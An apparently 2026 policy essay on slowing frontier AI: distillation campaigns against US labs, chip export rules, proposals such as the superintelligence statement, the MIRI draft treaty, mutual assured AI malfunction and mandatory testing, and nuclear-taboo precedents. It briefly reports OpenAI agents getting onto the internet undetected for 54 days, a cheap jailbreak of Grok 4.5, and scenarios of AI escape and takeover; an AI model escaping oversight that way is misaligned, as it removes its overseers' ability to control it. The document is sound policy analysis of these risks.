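For misuse, it makes some sense to argue that a company can relax its safeguards once a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones, and OpenAI reasoned in much the same way before it published gpt-oss. But Williams and colleagues point out that the argument works only if a terrorist knows about the less protected model, can easily switch to it and gains nothing by combining the two. Many people would use the best-known model. A company also has to judge its rival's abilities and safeguards from outside, which is hard when it can barely judge its own. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that required them. An aviation regulator would not accept a competitor's worse safety record as a reason for an airline to relax its safety measures.

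The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each system adds its own chance of escaping, however careless the other developer has been. If two systems each have a 1% chance, running both roughly doubles the risk.

If two companies both followed OpenAI's rule, they could not drive each other's safeguards down, since neither could set its own below the other's. But a third company with no such rule could lead both to lower their safeguards almost to its level. Companies might also lower their safeguards in many small steps, each defensible, until the total risk was far higher than anyone had intended.

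Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The comparison with competitors therefore applies to stopping as well as to safeguards. This resembles the race model, in which the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. The leader's chance of losing control (p in the formula) therefore depends partly on how close the followers are.

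### What the followers take from the leaders

Followers also depend on the leaders, and the best-documented way they do so is distillation, training one model on another's outputs. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September the company's count was close to 200 million, and the developers it named included Alibaba and Z.ai. That month three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and says that the Chinese government probably knew.

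The accusers have their own interests, since Anthropic competes with these companies and the US government is in a trade dispute with China. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture. China's Ministry of Commerce replied in July that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, and that American companies distil Chinese models too (unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026)). Reuters found better evidence that distilling American models is common by reading more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Many describe using American models to produce training material for smaller Chinese ones. Reuters adds that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips, so the documents are weaker evidence about China's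 flagship models.

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals. If so, the leaders are supplying followers with abilities but not the safeguards, although followers cannot easily copy what a closed model refuses to do.

In the autumn, the leaders made their models harder to copy, which gives some idea of how much the followers had been relying on them. OpenAI concentrated on protecting hidden reasoning, the steps a model works through before it answers. In its own attack tests, the success rate for extracting that reasoning from earlier requests fell from 54% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to unwire.hk. Anthropic estimated that its new defences had cut the amount of data unauthorised users could extract by 90 to 99%. Both companies were measuring their own work, but a researcher at a large Chinese technology company said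 in the same account that it might now take ten attempts to get as much useful data as one used to yield.

The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers turned to Google's models after other companies restricted distillation. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling from Meta's models as well. If a single leader withdrew its models or protected them perfectly, it would therefore slow the followers only until they found another source.

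### The reports of delay in November 2026

Computing power is the other dependency. Chinese developers have rented advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres because the US restricts their export to China. Figures cited by the investment bank Natixis put rented foreign computing at 23% of China's total in 2026 (The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*). Since November 19, a US rule has required licences for foreign data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. The threshold is roughly the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster.

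A week later Reuters reported delays at two Chinese companies (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Z.ai had not released GLM-5.5, which it had planned for November, and Moonshot feared that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027. At about the same time, a figure from a different source began to circulate, which said that Chinese models were now nine months behind American ones.

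| Claim | Original report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 may slip to early 2027 or later | Reuters | One person familiar with the matter |
| Moonshot's major releases may come a year or more apart instead of six months | Reuters | One person, assuming that Moonshot loses all foreign computing |
| The gap to the best US models may grow from 3–6 months to nine | The Information | One person's account of an internal DeepSeek estimate, assuming that distillation becomes impossible |

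The nine-month figure comes from a November 25 report by The Information, which SBS's *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체* summarises. The estimate covers only distillation and assumes a complete block, which nobody has achieved. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* puts the figure in a headline that also mentions export controls, so it appears to cover both. The article also cites Bloomberg on spare capacity in Asian data centres, which fits a loss of Chinese customers but doesn't show how far behind Chinese models are.

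The timing suggests that the chip rule had not yet had much effect by late November. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that operators already serving Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get permission ("SI", for super intelligence, is President Trump's term for AI). One of Reuters' sources blamed part of GLM-5.5's delay on the defences against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that the two measures would affect developers at different times. Copied outputs help most in the later stages of training, which developers repeat for every update, while computing power matters most for the enormous first stage of a new flagship.

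The sources were anonymous, and companies that want Washington to relax its rules have a reason to exaggerate the damage. But SBS also reports that a researcher at a major Chinese company said "We're finished", and that many of his colleagues wanted to leave AI training. That sounds more like real discouragement than lobbying.

The companies differ in how exposed they are. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Triolo considers 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap to widen for now, but thinks the shift to domestic chips could leave Chinese AI less vulnerable to outside pressure later. The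 leaders' home country may therefore lose its leverage over these followers.

### How long a halt would hold

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* disputes the argument that the US cannot slow down because China would catch up. It argues that China keeps up using about a sixteenth of America's AI computing power, but only with American help. On this view, an American slowdown combined with tighter controls would leave China with less to copy and fewer means of copying it.

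If the leaders froze their capabilities, a follower would catch up in roughly the time given by its lag divided by its speed relative to the leaders' former pace. A follower four months behind and moving just as fast would need four months. With DeepSeek's pessimistic lag of nine months and half the speed, it would need eighteen. Half the speed is a crude reading of Moonshot's fear that its releases might come half as often, since a company can release less often and improve more each time. The leaders' unreleased models would add some time to both figures.

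Eighteen months would matter a great deal but would not solve the problem. That time would also shrink if the leaders stopped training new models but kept selling their existing ones, because followers could keep distilling those until they caught up. After that, followers would have no stronger model to copy and nobody to show them which methods work, so they would probably slow down further. No one has tested this, because the leaders have not stopped for long.

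All of this evidence is about China. Chip rules do not stop Meta or xAI from training in the United States, and Tom's Hardware puts Meta ahead of the Chinese developers. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped on their own, the frontier would probably pass first to one of these American companies. Far.ai broke the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 for an estimated $58, so there is good reason to fear that the three would be handing the frontier to someone less careful. If American law instead halted every domestic developer, the Chinese developers would remain, and they are the followers whose dependence is best documented.

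### The calls to slow down

An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, and on September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. The Indian news agency ANI reported in September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk's support matters because xAI is one of the companies that might take over the lead. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" for people to keep control.

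The Trump administration said it would not approve any kind of pacing and that the country could not risk slowing down because China was not slowing down, according to the consultancy Trivium China. Trump told AI executives that "whoever wins AI, wins" (NDTV). Chinese diplomats also rejected a coordinated slowdown, and the state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". In September, ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models, and the big American companies launched or updated at least ten.

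Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for Trivium China, still thinks Beijing accepts that the risk is real, but not that China's own progress is the problem. In the same weeks the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that addressed existential risks from AI and criticised the American laboratories as hypocritical. China's position is understandable for a follower, because a slowdown that freezes everyone in place preserves the leader's lead, and the proposal came from a company that was also trying to cut off Chinese developers' access to its models.

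In the race model, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity. Chip controls and defences against distillation increase the lead, which gives the leader room to be careful, but they probably increase the enmity too. If the lead and the enmity both doubled, the leader's safety level would not change. Washington announced the new chip rule on November 16, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and China threatened countermeasures the same week.

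The two governments had agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said that the next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese government said that it would take place in November (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). There seems to be no public report of a separate session. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed there that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In its account of the talks, the Chinese government promised more cooperation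 on AI, but there was no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

Neither the reported agreement nor the Chinese account covers the pace of development, and Trump has declared that the US opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. The consultancy Trivium China identifies one event that could change the Chinese government's approach to open releases, a major security incident. But based on how China handled COVID-19, it expects China to close itself off rather than share what happened. Other countries might then learn little from the incident, and a near miss in China might not lead them to stop.

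## Whom each view would have a taboo bind

Washington says it cannot slow AI development while China continues, and Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to keep China behind. Each government objects to being the one restrained. Which of them a taboo would restrain first depends on what it forbids, and that depends on where the danger lies.

### From the danger to the addressee

To find the addressees of a prohibition, one can ask which act would lead to the catastrophe and who is able to commit it.

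On the leader view, building a superintelligence is itself dangerous, because it could escape during training or internal use, before any rule about releases applied. Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce one, so the taboo has to forbid building beyond some limit short of superintelligence. If that limit is near today's frontier, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could break it soon, so the taboo would bind them first.

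The taboo would also apply to governments. A company that stops alone gives up its place to a rival, and only the company itself judges whether it has kept its promise, so lasting restraint probably requires law. For the three leading companies, that means American law. A government could also build a superintelligence itself or order a company to build one.

A taboo would also have to bind the engineers who build the systems. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. In a profession that small, losing colleagues' respect could matter more than a fine.

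On the follower view, the dangerous acts are releasing a model and acquiring one. Acquiring includes downloading or stealing the weights and buying or renting the chips to run them. A taboo on acquiring would do little to stop the most dangerous people, since someone planning mass murder is unlikely to worry about disgrace. The taboo would have to bind their suppliers, who have reputations to lose: developers that publish weights, sites such as Hugging Face that host them, and companies that sell or rent chips. The leading laboratories would have to guard their weights against theft, but a ban on publishing would change little for them, because they already keep their best models closed.

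People who fear that careless followers will lose control of their own systems need a rule against building such systems, as on the leader view, but one that binds more developers. People who fear permanent dominance would forbid any government to build a superintelligence alone, so their rule would bind the few governments that could try.

### Equal rules with unequal effects

A rule can apply to everyone and still restrain only a few. If every developer in the world agreed today not to train a model more capable than the best existing one, the three leaders would have to stop at once, while Moonshot and Meta could carry on until they reached the limit.

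A worldwide ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, by contrast, would barely affect Anthropic, but Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral would have to change how they do business. The ban would mainly affect China. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. By Trivium China's count, roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face (those made by modifying another model) now start from Chinese ones.

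The agreement to stop at today's frontier would at first restrain only the leaders. At their recent pace, followers would reach the limit in four to seven months, though they might take longer without anyone to copy. The agreement would then have to restrain them too, or it would only have changed who builds the dangerous system. A law that named only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would fail at that point, as would a law for "frontier companies" unless its definition covered each new company that reached the limit.

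Scher and colleagues make a similar point about countries. They think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if the two countries paused together, without enforcement elsewhere, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

The list of addressees would keep growing after that, because each level of ability takes less and less computation to reach. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform, needed to train a model to a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do that in about a week. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer,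 the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, which is equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

A limit on the size of training runs would therefore have to fall every year to keep the same abilities out of reach, and each reduction would restrain more people. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and are sure it is undesirable. They would rather stop the fall in training costs by forbidding research into better training methods, which would bind scientists as well as companies. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

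### Four proposals compared

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty based on the same idea. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that great powers deter one another from seeking dominance through AI and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and hostile small states. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei proposes mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

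| Proposal | Forbidden act | Addressees | Exemptions | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement (Future of Life Institute) | Developing superintelligence | Nobody named; in practice, leading AI companies | None; the ban ends once scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and the public strongly supports it | None |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Training runs above 10^24 operations; research towards superintelligence | All member states and everyone under their laws; non-members get no AI chips | Existing models, small training runs, approved uses such as medicine | Chip registers, inspectors, interviews, whistleblowers, spying |
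| Deterrence and nonproliferation (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Seeking dominance through fully automated AI research; publishing models with expert-level weapons skills | Great powers; developers and chip sellers who might supply terrorists | Ordinary AI services; vetted researchers | Spying, inspections, tracking of chips |
| Mandatory testing (Anthropic) | Releasing a sufficiently capable model without testing it | Every developer of such a model, in any country | Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities | Tests for hacking, biological and alignment dangers |

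### The Statement and its missing addressee

The one-sentence Statement calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. It has gathered 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right. The organisers' own polling found that 64% of people agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

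The call applies to everyone, but the organisers clearly had the leaders in mind. Their introduction mentions "leading AI companies" that have announced superintelligence as a goal, and in the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the letter they accuse technology companies of pursuing dangerous technology without oversight or broad public consent. Neither text mentions open weights, and the ban would not affect a follower that published a model able to help someone make a pandemic virus.

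One objection is that nobody could enforce the taboo. A company could get around it by calling its next model a research assistant instead of a superintelligence. It is also unclear who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. A few dissenters might block one forever, or a company might claim one based on the views of its own researchers.

The organisers can reply that they were not writing a law but trying to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose the rush, and a taboo needs something like that. An engineer who privately thinks the work is wrong is more likely to refuse it if she knows that most people agree with her. The reply is good but incomplete, because an engineer who wanted to comply would also need to know which training run to refuse, and she can't work that out from the Statement.

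### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues try to draw that line. For the treaty's purposes, they define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can recognise such a system before it exists, they would presume that any unauthorised training run over the limit was an attempt to build one.

One proposed agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only training methods from an approved list. Within 120 days, each member state would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into registered facilities, and then update the register at least every 90 days. The United States and China would form a governing council and each have a veto. The council could admit other countries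 later.

This limit would restrain followers immediately. DeepSeek trained V3 with about three times as many operations as the limit allows, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. They would forbid anyone to retrain older models with more than 10^23 operations, which would at least prevent large improvements. Small modifications would remain legal, including those that remove a model's safeguards.

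A few months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had argued against relying on a moratorium. They say that armed forces want exactly the hazardous abilities that would trigger one, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. That is a strong objection to a voluntary pause but a weaker one to this treaty, which consists largely of verification. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make, so inspectors could count the chips.

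Scher and colleagues acknowledge that spies might miss a secret state project and that a new method might need far fewer chips. World leaders could then have to weigh the risk that someone was secretly building a superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building one themselves. The two governments also show no sign of wanting such a treaty. Scher and colleagues answer that the governments might want one later, and that they could begin by exchanging information and tighten the rules in stages.

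Others object that a body able to inspect computers and keep track of researchers could become a tool of tyranny. Scher and colleagues concede the danger but think the alternative is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give between one and ten people power over everyone else. This reply is persuasive if one expects somebody to succeed in controlling a superintelligence. MIRI generally expects nobody to, so the argument is aimed at more optimistic readers.

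### Deterrence between great powers

Hendrycks and colleagues would forbid a different act. They most fear what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a large population of AI systems designs its successors without human researchers. A state might start one hoping for permanent military superiority. They think the state would probably lose control of it, and that its rivals would be in danger whether it did or not.

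Those rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project. They could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, for a situation in which each great power holds back because it expects the others to wreck its project. They believe this situation already largely exists.

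They do not expect deterrence to work on terrorists, so they would keep the means out of terrorists' hands. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, track where the chips went, and agree never to allow the release of a model with an expert virologist's abilities. The proposal thus addresses the two dangers separately, aiming deterrence mainly at great powers and nonproliferation at suppliers.

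The division explains why Hendrycks and colleagues give the otherwise odd advice that American laboratories should not try to secure their weights against Chinese spies. That could take years and might mean dismissing the many Chinese nationals who work there, and they regard public release as the far greater threat. Someone who feared only the leaders would find this reasonable, but Amodei presumably would not, because he fears that an authoritarian state will take the lead.

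Critics might say that the paper encourages attacks on other countries. The paper denies this, saying that it describes a situation that may soon exist, just as analysts of nuclear deterrence described theirs without recommending nuclear war. This answers only part of the charge, because the paper also advises governments to get better at sabotaging AI projects by hacking, so that nobody has to resort to bombs.

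Timing is a more serious difficulty, because deterrence works only if rivals notice a recursion in time and can tell it from ordinary research. OpenAI took 54 days to understand that its own agents had got onto the internet, and foreign spies may not be quicker. AI's contribution to designing new models also grows gradually, so there may be no clear moment when assistance becomes automation. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a facility was complying, and want governments to explain in advance what would provoke them. Those measures would help, but they require much of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

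Deterrence is not a taboo either, because a government that holds back for fear of sabotage will go ahead once it thinks it can hide or defend its data centres. The rule against publishing an expert virologist model is closer to a taboo, since governments already treat biological weapons as unacceptable.

### Testing every capable model

Amodei's proposal for Anthropic does not require deciding beforehand whether leaders or followers are more dangerous. He thinks tests should settle whether open models add risk and whether developers can reduce it. A startup would lose its exemption once its model became capable enough. As capable models get cheaper to build, the rule would reach more developers without any change in the law.

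The Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica doubts that restrictions like these can work. He told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable ones from malicious people elsewhere. He also dislikes the idea of leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

Amodei would agree with much of this, since he thinks testing has to be global to be effective. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese scholars, Kyle Chan suggests that the two governments begin with common guidelines on what models may do in hacking, chemistry and biology. He wants to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which people who mean harm look for the least restrictive system in either country. Chan's plan addresses Stoica's point only for future models, because Z.ai has already released GLM-5.3 and it is too late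 for pre-release testing.

Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, raises another problem in Hall's article. Safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, such as the software that lets it run code and the permissions it has on a computer. A model could pass a test as a chatbot and become dangerous when someone connects it to better tools. Testers can give models the best tools available, but they cannot try tools that don't exist yet.

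The larger gap concerns the leaders, because the tests Amodei asked for in July would not affect a model that a laboratory used only internally. The risk assessments he proposed in September, which start with training, would cover more of the danger. But if regulators could only publish test results, testing would inform people without forbidding anything.

### China's objection to being the addressee

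China's leaders accept that AI is dangerous. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping listed four principles for international AI development. Many people took the first, "openness and common benefit", as an endorsement of open weights, but Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the second was to "ensure security and controllability", and that Xi ended by asking for better measures to guard against loss of control. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political system and critical infrastructure.

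Chinese officials reject the idea that China's progress is the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. He wanted Washington to keep restricting chip sales, but admitted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. Two days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI globally. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

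This position is older than the dispute over slowing down. In February 2025, after US Vice President J. D. Vance warned other countries against AI deals with authoritarian regimes, Guo said China took AI safety seriously but opposed "drawing lines along ideological differences" (NewsDrum's *China slams Vance's 'authoritarian regimes' jibe on accessing AI*). He also called for open-source AI.

Two Chinese contributors to Chan's collection describe a prohibition they could accept. Zheng Lefeng writes that the aim should be to keep the most dangerous abilities from terrorists and criminals, not to constrain either country's AI development. He wants to avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes". Qi Haotian calls for helping poorer countries manage AI, "not technological exclusion". Both take part in an unofficial dialogue, so they are not speaking for the government, but their view fits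 what officials have said.

The Chinese objection is strong against Amodei's combination of measures. If everyone slowed down while Washington went on denying China advanced chips, China would be agreeing to stay behind. The objection is much weaker against a fixed limit for everyone, because followers could keep advancing until they reached it and the American lead would disappear. Under the MIRI treaty, China would also have the same veto as the United States.

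For the same reason, Washington would probably dislike such a treaty, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. Trump has called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Each government is therefore willing to consider arguments about AI risk as long as the other has to stop first.

Zheng's proposal, if pursued seriously, would also have to restrain Chinese companies. Terrorists who wanted a powerful model without safeguards would probably download one, and Chinese companies publish many of the best. Webster thinks that Beijing could easily stop the companies from publishing weights but had so far not considered the risk unacceptable. The Ministry of Commerce has since proposed an export ban on hacking tools, which suggests that the government may be willing to bind Chinese companies as long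 as it sets the rule itself.

### A design for someone who is unsure

Someone who cannot decide between the two views can compare rules by how badly each would do if the view behind it were wrong. The formula for loss of control gives a rough comparison, assuming a leader with a 10% chance of catastrophe and five followers with a 20% chance each.

| Who builds a superintelligence | Total risk |
|---|---|
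| Everyone, and friendly systems stop 95% of followers' failures | 0.14 |
| Everyone, and friendly systems stop half of them | 0.47 |
| Everyone, and friendly systems stop none | 0.71 |
| Only the five followers | 0.67 |
| One follower, in breach of a universal limit | 0.20 |
| Nobody | 0 |

A halt by the leader alone does badly here, unless one thinks friendly systems would be useless. The figure of 0.67 is probably too high, since followers might slow down without a leader to copy, but the leader would still be relying on companies that had not promised to hold back.

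A universal limit can carry less risk than going ahead even if somebody might break it. If c is the chance that one follower breaks the limit and finishes a superintelligence, the risk under the limit is 0.2 × c. That is lower than 0.14, the best figure for going ahead, unless c is above roughly 70%. For a pessimist who puts every developer's chance of failure at 90%, the limit carries less risk whenever c is below 100%, because the risk is 0.9 × c under the limit and at least 0.9 for going ahead.

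These numbers cover only the years in which the limit lasts, and they leave out the value of the medicines and other benefits that people would have to wait for. They also leave out the danger that a secret builder who kept control would be the only owner of a superintelligence, the outcome that people worried about permanent dominance fear. Someone who fears that outcome more than loss of control should want a much smaller c before accepting the limit.

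The limit would also do nothing about misuse of models below it, so an undecided person should add the narrow ban on publishing models with an expert virologist's abilities. A believer in the leader view would lose little by accepting this ban, because it wouldn't affect most open models. If the follower view is right, the ban might prevent a pandemic. Hacking is a harder case because the same skills help defenders, and a ban there might do hospitals and software companies more harm than good.

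Both rules depend on measuring what models can do, so mandatory testing is a sensible first step. Testing would have to begin when a developer starts training or uses a model internally, and testers would have to try open models with their safeguards removed. The rules should specify levels of ability or computation, not particular companies or countries, so that they restrain each developer that reaches those levels.

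The remaining choice is where to set the limit on building, which affects who has to give something up on the first day. A limit at today's frontier would stop the American leaders at once but would not constrain Moonshot for some months, so China might accept it and Washington probably would not. The treaty's limit of 10^24 operations would, on the same day, stop developers in both countries from training new flagship models. It is fairer in that sense and leaves more room for error, but everyone would have to give up far more.

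## What nuclear and biological prohibitions show about binding the strong and the weak

Weapons prohibitions are the best evidence on whether a rule can hold if it binds only some countries. Two nuclear norms correspond fairly closely to the two views of AI risk. The taboo on using the bomb restrains the countries that have it, much as a ban on building superintelligence would at first restrain the leaders. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restrains the countries that don't have the bomb, much as a ban on publishing weights would mainly restrain followers. Governments and scientists have also tried rules that treat everyone alike and rules that began with the people furthest ahead.

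| Prohibition | Whom it restrains in practice | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo on using nuclear weapons (from the 1950s) | Countries with nuclear weapons | Nobody needs to, because a nuclear attack is obvious |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Countries without nuclear weapons | International inspectors |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All members alike | Nobody |
| Asilomar rules on gene splicing (1975) | Researchers, beginning with the leading ones | Funding agencies |
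| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | All members, none of which has nuclear weapons | International inspectors |

### A taboo that Washington resisted

Nina Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief that such use is wrong, so years without a nuclear attack don't by themselves prove that it exists. Few people held the belief in 1945. About 86% of Americans polled shortly after the war approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the 1950s, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought people would inevitably come to see battlefield nuclear weapons as conventional arms.

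The Second World War left two precedents for how to treat the atomic bomb. Air forces had burned whole cities, and the bomb could be seen as a more efficient way of doing the same. But armies had mostly left their poison gas unused, which suggested that a weapon could be available and still unacceptable. President Truman moved policy towards the second precedent in 1946, when he put the bomb under a civilian commission instead of the military. In 1948 a UN commission grouped it with chemical and biological arms as "weapons of mass destruction".

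Much of the pressure against nuclear weapons came from people and countries that did not have them. About 500 million people signed the 1950 Stockholm petition for a ban. The petition was partly a Soviet manoeuvre, since the United States relied more heavily on nuclear weapons and had more to lose if they became stigmatised. The American government opposed every proposal to ban their use. Tannenwald nevertheless finds that a tentative taboo against using them had emerged before the two superpowers reached a stalemate in the 1960s, so mutual fear cannot be the whole explanation.

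This is encouraging for anyone who wants a taboo on superintelligence, because Washington and Beijing both refuse to be restrained first. Robert Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, observes that arms control generally "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". That may be true of treaties, but a taboo can restrain a country that hasn't agreed to it. Tannenwald thinks small countries without nuclear weapons benefit most from the nuclear taboo, because they have no other protection against a nuclear attack. Most countries are in a similar position with superintelligence, since they have no frontier laboratory but would share the consequences if someone else's failed.

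### How much the taboo restrains

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but scholars disagree about how much credit the taboo against using them deserves. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025) reviews the dispute. The Korean War is good evidence for the taboo's influence. Many people in Eisenhower's administration thought atomic weapons could stop the Chinese counteroffensive, and China had none to retaliate with. On Tannenwald's account, Eisenhower held back because of how the public at home and abroad would react.

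Some surveys suggest that the nuclear taboo is weak. When Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical strike on al-Qaeda, they found little sign of moral restraint. Later surveys in several countries found that people prefer conventional weapons, all else being equal, but will support nuclear weapons if they work better. Carpenter and Montgomery then reran the al-Qaeda experiment with questions that reminded people of the laws of war, and found that norms against killing civilians did constrain opinion. These surveys measure public opinion, and presidents may feel more or less constrained than the public. The taboo has probably added some restraint beyond the fear of retaliation, but nobody knows how well it would hold without that fear.

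The taboo also forbids much less than a taboo on superintelligence would have to. Countries may own nuclear weapons, improve them and plan to use them. Nine countries had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). A taboo on superintelligence would have to forbid building it, and a training run is far easier to hide than a nuclear explosion.

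Tannenwald compares the nuclear taboo with the incest taboo, which survives many violations. The nuclear taboo is more fragile because only a few countries are involved and everyone would know about a violation. She distinguishes it, however, from rules that each side keeps only as long as the other does. A country might respond to a nuclear attack with conventional weapons precisely to keep the taboo alive. The AI companies' promises are currently closer to the weaker kind of rule, since several loosen when a rival is less careful.

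The nuclear taboo probably means little to terrorists, and Tannenwald suspects that some would relish breaking it. She therefore also wants strict control of weapons and fissile material. A rule against AI misuse would likewise have to bind suppliers rather than terrorists.

### What the countries without the bomb were promised

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons for the time being. All other members promise never to acquire any, and accept inspections to check that they comply. In return, the five promise to help with peaceful nuclear technology and, under Article VI, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The article sets no deadline. The inspections apply only to countries without nuclear weapons, and vLex's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* notes that the treaty provides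 no way to verify what the five do to stop the weapons from spreading.

The treaty has held better than one might expect of such a lopsided arrangement. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, while North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Members may leave on three months' notice if they judge that their supreme interests are in danger, so the countries most tempted to break the rule can withdraw instead. South Africa, by contrast, dismantled its small arsenal before joining in 1991.

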